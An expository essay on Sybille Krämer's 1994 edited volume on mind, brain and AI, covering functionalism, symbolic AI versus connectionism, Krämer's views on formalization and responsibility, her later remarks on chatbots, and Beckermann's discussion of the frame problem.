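# Sybille Krämer's "Geist – Gehirn – künstliche Intelligenz" (1994): a German debate on models of thinking

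## The book, its authors and the theories they discuss

*Geist, Gehirn, künstliche Intelligenz* (1994), in English "Mind, Brain, Artificial Intelligence", is a collection of essays on whether computers, neural networks or brain research can explain the human mind. Geist can also mean intellect or spirit, but "mind" is the closest English word here. The philosopher Sybille Krämer edited the 292-page book, and de Gruyter published it in Berlin and New York. The subtitle translates as "contemporary models of thinking" and identifies the book's origin as a Ringvorlesung at the Free University of Berlin, a public lecture series with a different speaker each session, often from a different discipline. The Library of Congress classified the book under artificial intelligence.

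Krämer had been a professor of theoretical philosophy at the Free University since 1989. Her earlier work was on the history of formalization, which means turning a task into operations on signs that a person can carry out by rule, without attending to what the signs mean. In long multiplication, for example, a schoolchild works through the digits column by column and gets the right answer without thinking about quantities. Krämer's *Berechenbare Vernunft* ("Calculable Reason", 1991) traces the link between such procedures and seventeenth-century rationalist philosophy.

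The volume's catalogue entries do not list its chapters, but other records document two of them. The philosopher Ansgar Beckermann wrote "Der Computer – ein Modell des Geistes?" ("The Computer – a Model of the Mind?"), on pages 71 to 87. He reprinted it in the first volume of his collected papers, *Aufsätze* (2012), for which he chose work that still convinced him and corrected only obvious mistakes. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner wrote "Über die Mechanisierbarkeit der Gefühle" ("On the Mechanizability of Feelings"), on pages 131 to 161. The two chapters fill 48 pages, about a sixth of the book, which is too little to treat them as representative of the whole.

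Krämer and other philosophers had already been arguing about these questions with engineers. In 1992 the VDI, the association of German engineers, published *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a discussion volume on the guiding ideas of AI research and who should answer for them. Its first part, on computers and the image of the human being, contained Andreas Kemmerling's *Der Geist als Computer* (1992) ("The Mind as Computer"), Krämer's essay asking whether "another Copernican turn" was under way, and a critique of AI based on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. In another VDI report, members of the association's AI committee, including Krämer, a biophysicist and computer scientists, set out their positions on what they called the "hard" thesis of AI, that the human being is an information-processing system.

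### Functionalism and the computational theory of mind

A woman recognises her neighbour Anna in a crowd. In the 1950s, some philosophers held that her recognising Anna is identical to an event in her brain. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others objected that this ties the mind to one material. An octopus can presumably feel pain, though its nervous system is very different from a human one, and it seems arbitrary to rule out that a creature made of some other material could feel pain too.

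Functionalism grew out of this objection. According to functionalists, a state is the recognition of Anna because of its causal role, meaning what typically causes it and what it causes in turn. Light from Anna's face causes it in someone who has met her before. It leads to the belief that Anna is here, to a wave, and to surprise if she was supposed to be in Hamburg. Any state with this role is a recognition of Anna, whether it occurs in nerve cells or in silicon. A psychologist can therefore study the role without first knowing the material, much as two chess players can discuss a move without caring what the pieces are made of. A machine could in principle have a mind, though functionalism does not specify which machines do.

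Phenomenal consciousness, or what it feels like to be in a mental state, remains a difficulty for functionalism. Suppose a machine had an inner state with all the causes and effects of the woman's recognition but felt no flash of familiarity. A functionalist has to argue either that this is impossible or that the theory was never meant to explain feeling. Dörner's chapter on mechanizing feelings bears on this problem, as does the work of the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who in the same years was trying to explain consciousness through the picture that a system forms of itself.

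Functionalism also leaves open how a state comes to have its causal role. A ticket machine that has taken one coin and needs a second is in a functional state, but nobody credits it with thoughts. According to the computational theory of mind, which is meant to fill this gap, thinking is a kind of computation on inner representations. A representation is an inner state that stands for something, such as Anna's face. A computation transforms representations according to their form alone.

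According to Beckermann, this proposal separates cognitive science, in the singular, from the many sciences that study cognition. In *Ist eine Sprache des Geistes möglich?* (1997), he explained that cognitive scientists share both a subject and an approach to explanation, namely information processing. He considered the American philosopher Jerry Fodor the main representative of this idea. On Fodor's account, the woman's belief that Anna is at the stop consists in a certain computational relation to an inner representation with that content. If she merely hopes that Anna is there, she stands in a different relation to the same representation.

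Reasoning then consists of combining representations. The woman has one representation that amounts to "that person is Anna" and another that amounts to "Anna lives on the third floor". Because "Anna" occurs in the right positions in both, a mechanism can assemble a third, "that person lives on the third floor". A clerk who had never met any of these people could do the same by matching letters, and would always derive true sentences from true ones. This is again formalization, now applied to what happens in the head, which partly explains why a historian of seventeenth-century calculation was interested in AI.

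The clerk also shows where the theory is weakest, because he does not know who Anna is. If the mechanism in the woman's brain works the way he does, something other than matching forms has to explain how she knows what her own thoughts are about. The American philosopher John Searle based an influential argument against the computer model on this point in 1980, and it was still actively debated in Germany in the early 1990s.

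### Rules and networks

Symbolic AI is the engineering tradition that fits this theory most closely. Its programs solve problems by transforming symbol structures according to explicit rules written by the programmer. A very small program for recognising Anna might take three yes-or-no features as input: dark eyebrows, wide-set eyes and glasses. Its rule could be that if the person has dark eyebrows and wide-set eyes, it is Anna. The programmer leaves glasses out of the rule, knowing that people take them off.

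Anyone can check why a program like this reached its conclusion, and the result, "this is Anna", can be used directly in further reasoning about the third floor. But a camera delivers brightness values, and somebody has to write the rules that lead from those values to "wide-set eyes", even when the face is in shadow, in profile or ten metres away. People recognise faces without being able to say how they do it, so they can't tell the programmer which rules to write. Symbolic programs did much better at tasks that already had explicit rules, such as chess. Reinhard Golecki's *Können Computer denken?* (1994), an introduction to AI for the upper classes of Hamburg's schools, takes up computer chess as its first topic under human and artificial intelligence.

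Connectionists model thinking with networks of simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned. The idea was already decades old in 1994. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described nerve cells as logical elements in 1943, and around 1960 Frank Rosenblatt was training a device he called the perceptron. A single unit shows the principle. It receives the same three features as the program above, each as a 1 or a 0, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. If the sum is greater than 1.5, the unit fires, which counts as "Anna". All the weights start at zero, and the trainer corrects them after each picture the unit gets wrong. If the unit missed Anna, the trainer adds the picture's three numbers to the three weights. If it fired at somebody else, the trainer subtracts them.

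| Picture | Eyebrows, eyes, glasses | Sum | Result | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna with glasses | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | silent, wrong | 1, 1, 1 |
| Berta with glasses | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | fires, wrong | 0, 1, 0 |
| Anna without glasses | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | silent, wrong | 1, 2, 0 |

With the last set of weights, the unit classifies all three pictures correctly. Glasses no longer affect the result, though nobody programmed this. But the unit still does not follow the programmer's rule. Clara, who has light eyebrows, wide-set eyes and glasses, gets a sum of 2, so the unit wrongly classifies her as Anna. If Clara's picture is added to the training set, three more corrections produce the weights 1, 2 and −1, which sort all four pictures correctly. The −1 for glasses is hard to interpret. It resulted from the particular pictures and the order in which they were presented, and it does not correspond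 to any rule a person would have written about Anna.

A single unit cannot learn every distinction. For instance, no choice of weights and threshold will make it fire only when exactly one of two features is present. Networks with layers of units between input and output can learn this distinction. In a 1986 paper, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for training such layers that works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. The paper did much to revive connectionism. A network could now start from the brightness values themselves and form its own intermediate features, which was the step where people writing rules had got stuck.

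Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism in 1988 on the grounds that thoughts have parts which can change places. Anyone who can think that Anna recognises Berta can also think that Berta recognises Anna. In their view, a symbol system has this ability automatically, since both thoughts use the same parts. A network might learn the first thought and not the second, and if it learns both, that still needs explaining. Connectionists replied that trained networks can acquire the ability without storing anything like sentences.

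This quarrel was mostly about what kind of computation the mind performs, not whether it computes at all. A network also transforms inputs into outputs step by step, and if its patterns of activity stand for faces or features, it too computes on representations, though not sentence-like ones. So a contributor to a volume like Krämer's could reject symbolic AI entirely and still hold the computational theory of mind in its broad form. Rejecting the broad form as well would require showing that thinking involves something that no transformation of representations supplies, such as an understanding of what the representations mean.

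Since then, AI engineering has moved to the connectionist approach, and today's leading systems are trained neural networks. This shift has not settled the philosophical question. *Ist alles berechenbar?* (2025), a German monograph on the computer model of the mind, still treats the computational theory as a research programme with some heuristic value rather than a justified reduction of mind to computation.

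### The claims of brain research

Brain researchers started from the brain to study how we recognise a face, such as that of the woman at the tram stop. Neurologists had long known of patients with damage to certain regions towards the back and underside of the brain who could see eyes, nose and mouth perfectly well but could not tell whose face it was. In the 1970s and 1980s, physiologists recorded from single cells in the temporal lobes of monkeys and found some that responded strongly to faces and weakly to most other things. Such findings are evidence against the view that the brain is irrelevant to psychology, but not against functionalism, because functionalists expect something in the brain to play the role in recognising faces, and these findings suggest a candidate.

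The more ambitious claim, that brain research would settle the question of the mind altogether, met with resistance. In *Geist-Gehirn-Problem "bewältigt"?*, the philosopher Gregor Schiemann asked whether the mind–brain problem had been "mastered" and answered "by no means". He saw the claim as part of an effort by natural scientists, under way since the nineteenth century, to reduce philosophy to insignificance.

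Some of the doubt came from within biology. In *Limits of Natural Science*, Hennig Stieve (1995) compared brains with computers, starting from the criterion that pure natural science can investigate only what independent observers can observe. In the tram stop example, any number of physiologists can check which of the woman's cells are active, but they can learn of her sense of familiarity only from what she reports. Stieve added "at least for the time being" when he wrote about the methods science lacks here, so his limit partly reflects the instruments available in 1995.

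In 1925 the British philosopher C. D. Broad drew a distinction that specifies how much a brain researcher would have to show to explain the mind. Beckermann sharpened it in an essay of 2000. Suppose it is a law of nature that every complex thing with certain parts in a certain arrangement has some property. The property is mechanically explainable if the general laws that govern the parts already imply that a thing so built has all the features characteristic of that property. It is emergent if the law holds but nobody could derive the property from the parts, even in principle.

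A list of which cells fire when Anna appears gives a correlation, but emergent properties also correlate with cell activity. To explain the recognition mechanically, a researcher would have to derive it from how nerve cells behave in general and how these ones are connected. This looks like an enormous but intelligible task if recognition is understood as a causal role, leading from Anna's face to the wave. It is much less clear what a derivation of the feeling of familiarity would have to arrive at, since the characteristic feature of a feeling is how it feels.

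## Krämer's view: mind, consciousness and the use of symbols

In 1992, Krämer wrote two texts for engineers about how she thought AI was affecting the concept of mind. These were an essay on "another Copernican turn" for the VDI discussion volume and four theses for the round table at a VDI symposium in Bonn that September. The theses were published in 1994, the same year as the Berlin lectures. She did not write either text to introduce those lectures, so the texts are evidence of her own view in these years and not of how she presented her contributors.

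Krämer thought that theories of thinking that no longer require consciousness replace one concept of mind with another, one that leaves out responsibility. She took this change seriously as a fact of intellectual history but rejected it, mostly on moral grounds.

### Thinking on paper

Krämer distinguishes two projects that are both usually called AI. The first is building *Denkzeuge*, "tools for thinking" (a pun on *Werkzeuge*, tools), which take over mental work. The second is a theory of what mind is, which she calls metaphysics. In her view, Descartes and Leibniz, often regarded as the forefathers of AI, are forefathers only of the tools, and the theory contradicts what they believed about the mind.

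The tools begin with writing. Writing can convey knowledge to someone elsewhere, as a letter does, but decimal numerals and algebra also let the writer solve problems on the page. Krämer calls such notations operative writing. In operative writing, each object in a domain must correspond to a sign, and the lawful relations between the objects must correspond to rules for forming and transforming the signs. She calls a notation of this kind a symbolic machine, even when a person works through it with pencil and paper.

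Her example at the round table was 7777 × 8888, which almost nobody can do in their head. On paper, eight times seven is 56, so the person writes 6 and carries 5. The next eight times seven, plus the 5, is 61, so they write 1 and carry 6. Two more steps complete the row, 62216. Because every digit of 8888 is an 8, the same row appears four times, each time one place further to the right.

| Step | Digits on the page |
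|---|---:|
| 7777 × 8, for the thousands | 62216000 |
| The same row for the hundreds | 6221600 |
| For the tens | 622160 |
| For the units | 62216 |
| Columns added up | 69121976 |

The person never has to think of sixty-two million of anything, or know why the rows shift. The method works because 8888 is 8000 + 800 + 80 + 8. Somebody once had to understand this, but the person calculating does not. If the digits are right and in the right columns, the answer is also true of the quantities. Krämer argues that in this sense truth reduces to correctness. Written calculation became common in Europe in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. She sees artificial intelligence as beginning with symbolic machines like this method, long before the computer.

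Descartes and Leibniz both wanted to extend the technique to the rest of science, but they disagreed about whether it was good to forget what the symbols meant. Descartes designed a picture language modelled on geometry so that anyone using the symbols would keep their meaning in mind. Leibniz saw forgetting as the advantage, and preferred algebra because people can follow its rules blindly, as Theseus followed Ariadne's thread. He planned a universal calculus that would derive every true sentence and decide whether any given sentence was true. Twentieth-century logicians proved that no such calculus is possible. Krämer is more interested in an assumption behind the plan, that a real machine can carry out whatever people can fully formalize.

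Krämer's example of long multiplication does not show that the mind computes. The computational theory of mind concerns representations inside the head, and the digits in her example are on paper. People write them down because they are so bad at doing the task in their heads. A defender of the theory could reply that the mind computes in some other way and only runs out of memory. That may be true, but long multiplication is not evidence for it.

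The example does help the defender by proving that the thing is possible. In the same VDI volume, Kemmerling reconstructed the usual argument for a symbol-processing mind. When we explain what people do, we assume that processes inside them respond to the content of their perceptions and wishes and also move their bodies. The programmed computer is the only material system we understand that combines the two, since it manipulates symbols according to their physical shape while respecting their content. On this argument, we therefore have to assume that the mind does the same. A pupil doing long multiplication is an older case of the same combination. But having only one model that we understand is a fairly weak reason to believe it, even if it justifies trying the model out.

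In her essay Krämer drew the line in about the same place. She wrote that the rationalists and AI are akin in their technique of knowing but not in their concept of mind. At the round table she went further, saying that symbolic machines make mind realisable "without consciousness". Her example does not support so strong a claim. A person multiplying on paper stops attending to quantities but is fully conscious of digits, columns and carried numbers, and will notice a row that has slipped. A pocket calculator works without any consciousness, but whether what happens in it should be called mind is an open question. In the essay Krämer takes a more careful formula from Leibniz, that such techniques can run without mind. This supports only the claim that people can act like machines when they use symbols.

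Krämer also told the engineers that there is no natural, untouched thinking, because language, writing and images always shape the intellect. If she is right, nobody can study what the mind does without these tools. The ability to calculate would then be something people acquire from a culture rather than a program that runs in every head.

### A mind without a subject

Krämer argues that, for the rationalists, only a subject could have a mind, and being a subject meant two things. The first was the ability to say "I". Descartes doubted everything he could, but he could not doubt that he was thinking, because doubting is itself thinking. Unlike ordinary knowledge, this certainty cannot turn out to be false, and a third-person description does not fully capture it. Others may know that Descartes doubts, but only he can know it as "I doubt". So at least one piece of knowledge cannot be spelled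 out completely, whereas AI, as Krämer describes it, rests on the belief that all human knowledge processing can be.

The second is responsibility. In Descartes's theory of judgement, the intellect supplies ideas and the will accepts or rejects them. People err when the will accepts something the intellect has not grasped clearly, so Descartes treats error as akin to sin. On this account, people can be blamed for their thinking. At the round table, Krämer added John Locke's view that only persons have minds, and that a person is someone who can be held to account.

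Krämer argues that AI researchers want a concept of mind that fits any species and, in principle, a machine. To get one, they equate mind with intelligent activity, and intelligent activity with information processing. Their idea of information processing comes from the computer or, among connectionists, from the Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. These definitions include no "I" and no one who answers for a judgement, so she concludes that a system could have complete cognitive competence without any moral competence.

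Krämer compares this with the humiliations that Freud listed. Copernicus moved human beings out of the centre of the universe, Darwin put them among the animals, and Freud himself denied that they were masters in their own house. Now they were losing their special claim to mind. In her longer history, the Greeks saw mind as the order of the cosmos, Christians as a creative power of God, Descartes as the consciousness of an individual, and cognitive scientists as what a machine does. She also notes an unexpected parallel between AI and the work of Nietzsche, Heidegger and the French deconstructionists, who had also been trying to separate mind from the subject, for reasons unrelated to engineering.

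Krämer moves from diagnosis to rejection at the end of the essay. She writes that the world's problems call for courageous decisions about values, which more efficient information processing cannot supply. In her view, the new concept sacrifices too much and amounts to a "moral amputation" of our image of ourselves.

This does not work as an argument against a theory, because a theory can be true and still be bad for us. If thinking is information processing, it remains so even if believing this makes people less responsible. Krämer seems to have accepted this by September, when she said that guiding images orient or disorient people rather than being right or wrong. She concluded that the only problem with AI is that human beings might begin to understand themselves the way AI models them.

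Krämer did offer the round table two arguments that bear on whether the computational theory is true. One concerns buying a car. A buyer could list requirements, compare them with what each model offers and calculate the best match. Krämer says most people instead choose a car that suits their way of life and their self-image, and that such a choice sets a value without deriving it from other values. She claims that information processing can model how people adapt to goals, but not how they set values in this way. She quotes the jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that a decision, "normatively considered", is born out of nothing. That qualification weakens her argument more than she allows. Even if no further value justifies the choice, some process in the buyer may still have caused it, and this matters since the computational theory is about causes.

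Krämer's other argument, about rules, is better. She says that a rule stops being a rule when programmers turn it into an algorithm. Following Wittgenstein, she holds that anyone who can follow a rule must also be able to recognise it as valid, reject it, and break or change it. People learn this by taking part in a public way of life. A pupil who writes 1 instead of 2 has made a mistake by a standard she accepts, whereas a calculator with a damaged circuit just displays a different digit, which only a person can call wrong. So even a pupil who multiplies "like a machine" is doing something that the machine is not. An AI researcher could object that programs also check and correct their own results. Krämer would have to answer that checking against a stored standard is different from accepting one, but in her short statement she asserts this difference without arguing for it.

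### Allies and opponents

The moderator in Bonn, the computer scientist Ipke Wachsmuth, had asked the panel whether the image of the information-processing system connects morality and cognition or separates them. Gerhard Strube, a cognitive scientist from Freiburg, gave the answer furthest from Krämer's. He defended Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that the ability to form and transform symbols is necessary and in principle sufficient for intelligence, at least in the core area of thought, memory and language. A working system would also need a suitable architecture, a minimum of complexity, and senses and limbs that link its symbols to an environment.

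Strube did not regard consciousness as dispensable. He argued that thinking would go differently without it, because consciousness monitors what is going on in the system and lets a person try out actions in thought before performing them. If he is right, Krämer's description of the new theories is too simple, since an information-processing theory can keep consciousness by giving it a function. But Strube describes a kind of supervision, while Krämer was asking about someone who can be held responsible. The two are closer on responsibility than they seem, since Strube agreed that upbringing and culture bind human thinking to norms and that nobody should expect this of AI systems. He concluded that intelligent computers would be a different species, intelligent but not like humans; for Krämer, they would have an intellect but no mind.

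Kemmerling's essay helps to locate this disagreement. The thesis that the mind is a computer, as he defines it, covers only higher cognitive abilities such as inference, learning and problem solving, and feeling and willing are not directly its subject. Krämer's complaint that it omits the will would then be no objection. But she believes, with Descartes, that there is no judgement without the will, so an account of inference that leaves it out has not explained inference either. The dispute turns on whether the intellect can be separated in this way. Kemmerling also keeps five claims apart which Krämer tends to run together. One can consider it illuminating for psychology to treat the mind as a computer, or possible to write a theory of cognition as a program, without believing that every mind is a symbol-processing machine or that every sufficiently complex machine has a mind. Her criticism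 touches only the last two. (The fifth claim is functionalism itself.)

Kemmerling was not enthusiastic about the computer model. He gives the example of someone who drinks from a glass with closed eyes and correctly says, "That's lime juice". It makes sense, he writes, to speculate about the steps that led to the answer and to write them out as a program, but it is not clear what it would mean to say that the program offers an analogy for the taste. He thus finds that the model lacks experience, the phenomenal consciousness that also occupied Metzinger, while Krämer finds that it lacks self-consciousness and a person who can answer for a judgement.

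Of the technical panelists, the computer scientist Günther Görz came closest to Krämer's view. He saw no sound argument that cognition is *nothing but* information processing, and added that AI needs no such claim, either as a science or as a technology. He thought intelligence arises when people deal with one another and with machines, so there is no need to ascribe it to the machine by itself. Rolf Eckmiller, who worked on neural networks in Düsseldorf, staged an imaginary trial of the question and concluded that no individual is competent to judge it, so each person has to choose a working hypothesis. He had made his own choice clear in the earlier volume, where he wrote that it could be liberating to think of himself as an automaton with built-in goals. If guiding images are to be judged by whether they orient people, Krämer needs some way to show that Eckmiller is mistaken about himself.

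Krämer accuses AI researchers of abolishing Descartes's subject, whereas Barbara Becker and Christoph Lischka, who wrote the phenomenological critique in the VDI volume, accuse them of keeping it. In symbolic AI, they argue, a knowing subject still faces a finished world and forms representations of it. Following Maurice Merleau-Ponty, they hold that people first come to know the world through their bodies, by moving and acting in it, and form representations only later. The two diagnoses can both be correct, because Becker and Lischka are discussing how a knower relates to the world and Krämer how a person relates to herself. All three agree about rules. According to Becker and Lischka, applying even a rigid rule is always slightly creative, so they expected attempts to capture human practice in expert systems, programs that store the rules of specialists, to fall short.

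The dispute continued after the 1990s. Wolfgang R. Köhler and Hans-Dieter Mutschler edited *Ist der Geist berechenbar?* (2003) ("Is the Mind Computable?"), a collection directed against reductionist computer models, to which Kemmerling again contributed. In his chapter, *Zur Kritik des Funktionalismus*, Godehard Brüntrup (2004) separated functionalism as a guide for empirical research from functionalism as a metaphysical thesis, the same distinction Kemmerling had drawn for the engineers. Krämer's concern with the will also returned. According to Tobias Müller's review of the collection, *Es rechnet, also bin ich?* (2005), Köhler tried to show what areas of freedom remain open to the human mind.

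### Chatbots

In the 1990s Krämer could say that AI mattered as an idea and hardly at all as a technology. The second half of that judgement no longer holds, and she has since returned to the subject. Krämer (2024), in *Die Nicht-Vernunft der Chatbots* ("The Non-Reason of Chatbots"), a lecture in Cologne, defined chatbots as synthetic media, trained on huge bodies of data, that generate texts which people find plausible. (She named convolutional networks as their architecture. Chatbots are in fact built on a different one, the transformer, but her argument does not depend on this.)

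Krämer's English essay *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?* asks how chatbots can give appropriate and sometimes complex answers although they neither understand human language nor have access to the world. She takes this lack of understanding as the fact to be explained, but readers who doubt that chatbots lack understanding will want an argument first. The claim that they have no access to the world also fits a program that only continues text better than one that also takes in camera images. Her explanation starts from what she calls the cultural technique of flattening, which is the use of inscribed and illustrated surfaces, such as a page with a multiplication written out in columns. She regards this technique as a springboard for digitalization. A surface has no depth, and human beings restore the "amputated" dimension, as Krämer puts it,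 by interpreting what they read.

This largely continues her view of the 1990s. She still holds that operations on signs run without regard to meaning, which people supply. But in 1992 she feared that people would model their view of themselves on the machine, whereas she now begins by advising them not to think of the machine as a person, because people and technology work together successfully by being different.

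Language models are also somewhat hard to reconcile with her older account of formalization. A symbolic machine needed fully stated rules and signs that correspond unambiguously to objects, and it guaranteed that a correct calculation was a true one. A chatbot can write a letter of condolence, although nobody has written such rules for the task. It also doesn't guarantee truth. Krämer's 2024 definition uses the word "plausible", and readers have to check for themselves whether a plausible text is also true.

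## Beckermann: in what sense the computer is a model of the mind

Krämer worried about people who come to see themselves as computers. In his chapter of her volume, Beckermann asked whether the computer helps to explain how people think, and why this idea had become so dominant since Alan Turing's 1950 essay "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". His answer starts three hundred years earlier, with Descartes.

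### A universal instrument

Descartes is best known for the thesis that the mind is not physical, but Beckermann stresses his other thesis, that everything else in nature works mechanically, even the most highly developed animals. In the Aristotelian tradition, a living thing had a soul, an organising principle that could not be explained by the arrangement of its parts. Descartes thought he could do without such principles, and offered mechanical explanations of the heartbeat, nutrition, perception, memory and even reproduction. He took machines as his guide. In a clock, weights and wheels determine everything that happens. In a church organ, stops and keys open particular pipes. The garden designers of his time used hydraulic controls to make statues move.

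Descartes did not extend mechanical explanation to thinking and speaking. In the *Discourse on the Method* he argued that no machine could put words together as people do to share their thoughts. He also argued that a machine might do some things well but would fail at others, because each of its actions needs a special arrangement of its organs, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion. A clock, for example, needs more wheels to play a tune, and nobody can add wheels for every situation that might come up. Beckermann notes that Descartes said very little about why thought resists mechanical explanation, and suspects that the universality of reason was the decisive reason.

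Later philosophers took the limit as a challenge. Julien Offray de La Mettrie titled his 1748 book *L'homme machine* ("Man a Machine"). According to Beckermann, these philosophers could only assert their conclusion, because nobody had a model of a mechanism with universal abilities before the computer.

### From calculating to proving

In 1936 Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Different tables give machines for different tasks, such as adding or multiplying. He proved that there is also a universal machine, which can do what any other such machine does when given its description. So a single fixed arrangement of parts can perform indefinitely many tasks if the instructions change. Beckermann also credits Turing with proving that every computable function has a machine that computes it. This is closer to a proposed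 definition of "computable" than to a proven result, though almost everybody accepts it.

But this machine is universal only for calculation, and Beckermann writes that nobody ever thought the mind's abilities come down to calculating arithmetical functions. Logicians supplied the link to reasoning. In 1930 Kurt Gödel proved that first-order predicate logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not", is complete. This means that there are formal rules for deriving from given premises every formula that follows from them, and no others. The rules apply to the shapes of the formulas, so a machine can follow them.

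A machine can try all derivations in order of length. If the formula follows from the premises, the machine will eventually find a proof, but if the formula does not follow, the search may never end. Suppose the premises are that Anna's building has a first floor and that above every floor there is another. It does not follow that Anna is at home, but a program that simply keeps deriving will get a second floor, a third, a fourth and so on without end. A million steps without a proof would not show that there is none, since the proof might take a million and one. A cleverer program could recognise this particular case, but Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can recognise all such cases.

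AI researchers at first made little use of logic, and their early programs played board games by other methods. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, which was meant to solve problems of any kind, but within a few years it was clear that it could not handle more complex problems without special knowledge of each field. In 1965 J. A. Robinson published resolution, an efficient method of proof that is easy to program. To show that a conclusion follows, the program assumes that it is false and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the program is given the sentences "Anna is out or the light is on" and "the light is off", and has to prove that Anna is out. It assumes that she is not out. Together with the first sentence, this gives "the light is on", which contradicts the second, so Anna is out.

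A universal problem solver now required only one more assumption, that every problem can be reduced to deriving a formula from premises. Beckermann calls research based on this assumption the logicist programme. To get its battery out of a room, for example, a robot would search for an action from which it can derive that the battery is outside. If the assumption were true, any system capable of automatic proof would be Descartes's universal instrument, built from ordinary parts. The proof system, rather than the computer as such, would then be the possible model of the mind.

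### Three robots and a bomb

The best-known difficulty for this programme is the frame problem. Beckermann introduces it with a story from *Cognitive Wheels*, a 1984 essay by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot called R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but it had not inferred that pulling the wagon out would also bring the bomb.

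The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before performing it. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next robot, R2D1, can also label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to the list of those it has to ignore.

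R1D1's proof about the walls illustrates the narrow frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. They represented the world as a series of situations, each consisting of all the facts true in it, and treated an action as a function from one situation to the next. One of their axioms might be that a living thing which goes from y to z is at z afterwards. This doesn't imply that the thing keeps its colour, so the programmer has to add that as a frame axiom, along with similar axioms for its other properties and for every other action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan puts the total for M actions and N properties at almost M times N. A robot with 100 actions and 500 properties would need nearly 50,000 axioms, and would spend most of its time proving that things had stayed the same.

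The programmer cannot just add a rule that everything always keeps its colour, because painting is also an action. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, avoids this problem by not deriving the unchanged facts. It stores each situation as a data structure, makes the changes that an action brings about, and leaves the rest alone, an approach known as "letting sleeping dogs lie".

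Dennett objected that it brings back R1's mistake. If the definition of pulling the wagon gives the wagon a new position but does not mention its load, the program still records the bomb as being in the room. In his own example, someone carries a plate to the table, and the program still records the turkey as being in the kitchen. A programmer can patch the definition of "plate", but doing so creates other problems.

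Beckermann leaves open whether STRIPS solves the narrow problem, because he thinks a deeper one would remain even if it did. An action can also change many things. Pulling out the wagon turns its wheels, makes a noise and alters the battery's distance from every object in the building. A program that works out all this before acting will be too late, and sorting the results afterwards, as R2D1 does, saves no time. It has to avoid drawing the irrelevant inferences, which seems possible only if it already knows where they lead. Beckermann calls this oddly paradoxical. Dennett uses a remark by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky to explain why adding rules about relevance does not help a system that works by deduction. Every new axiom permits more conclusions, so the system still derives all the unwanted ones, plus statements about their irrelevance.

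Hayes protested that this was not the frame problem. AI researchers already knew the difficulty of keeping a program from getting lost in valid but useless conclusions, and called it the control problem or the search problem. In his encyclopedia entry *Frame Problem*, Eric Lormand (1998) reports that Hayes and his colleague Drew McDermott saw no connection between the philosophers' further issues and the original one. Beckermann dismisses the dispute as a quarrel about words, since nobody denied that the relevance problem exists and is extremely hard.

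Hayes had a better point than Beckermann allows, because the two problems turned out differently. To solve the narrow one, logicians developed systems in which a program can assume that things stay as they are and withdraw that assumption when new information contradicts it. Lormand describes a case that made this difficult. A program assumes that living creatures stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded. Someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at Fred. The program can conclude that Fred dies, but it can equally conclude that Fred lives and the gun became unloaded during the wait. Each conclusion gives up one assumption, so the logicians needed a further reason to prefer the first. They found workable answers, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the narrow problem is now "more-or-less solved". The relevance problem was still open when Shanahan wrote that encyclopedia entry,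 so the two can hardly be the same problem.

### Haugeland's map

Beckermann takes his diagnosis from another American philosopher, John Haugeland. In Haugeland's view, the logicist programme and the attempts to improve it share an assumption, that a system must store its knowledge of the world in sentence-like form. What a set of sentences implies cannot simply be read off them, so a system has to derive it. Haugeland's example has two sentences about three towns:

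- A is 100 km north of B.
- A is 200 km northwest of C.

These sentences determine where B is in relation to C, but someone has to work it out. Northwest is halfway between north and west, so A is 200 ÷ √2, or about 141 km, west of C and the same distance north of it. B is 100 km south of A, so it is 141 km west and 41 km north of C. By Pythagoras, the distance from C to B is √(141² + 41²), or about 147 km, and the direction is roughly west-northwest. A third sentence saying that B is 600 km west of C would contradict the first two, but a program will detect this only if it has premises about geometry and derives the contradiction.

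The problem hardly arises on a map. Once A is in the right place relative to C, and B is in the right place relative to A, the map also shows B's position relative to C, though nobody entered it. And nobody can draw B 600 km west of C without moving one of the other towns. Haugeland concludes that such representations often make it unnecessary to calculate consequences.

R1 would have benefited from a scale model of the room. If it had pulled the toy wagon, the toy bomb would have come along, and the toy walls would have kept their colour without the robot having to prove that they would. R2D1 would have gained less, because the wheels of the toy wagon also turn, and the robot would still have to pay attention to the bomb rather than the wheels. A computer that stores a map as coordinates still has to calculate the distance between B and C, although only when asked for it. It is also hard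 to draw a bomb that is either on the wagon or under it, though easy to describe one in a sentence.

Beckermann says that if Haugeland is right, the frame problem seems to be merely an artefact of the assumption that representations are like sentences. This goes too far, because the map shows that the effort of keeping track of consequences depends on the form of representation, but not how a system finds the consequences that matter.

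### Clocks, organs and programs

AI researchers also use methods other than deduction, so Beckermann widens his question to whether there can be intelligent problem solvers whose abilities rest only on the kinds of symbol processing usual in AI. The frame problem shows that such systems would need to find their solutions in time as well as be universal. He concludes that if AI cannot give up the assumption of sentence-like representation, systems built by its usual methods cannot be adequate models of the mind.

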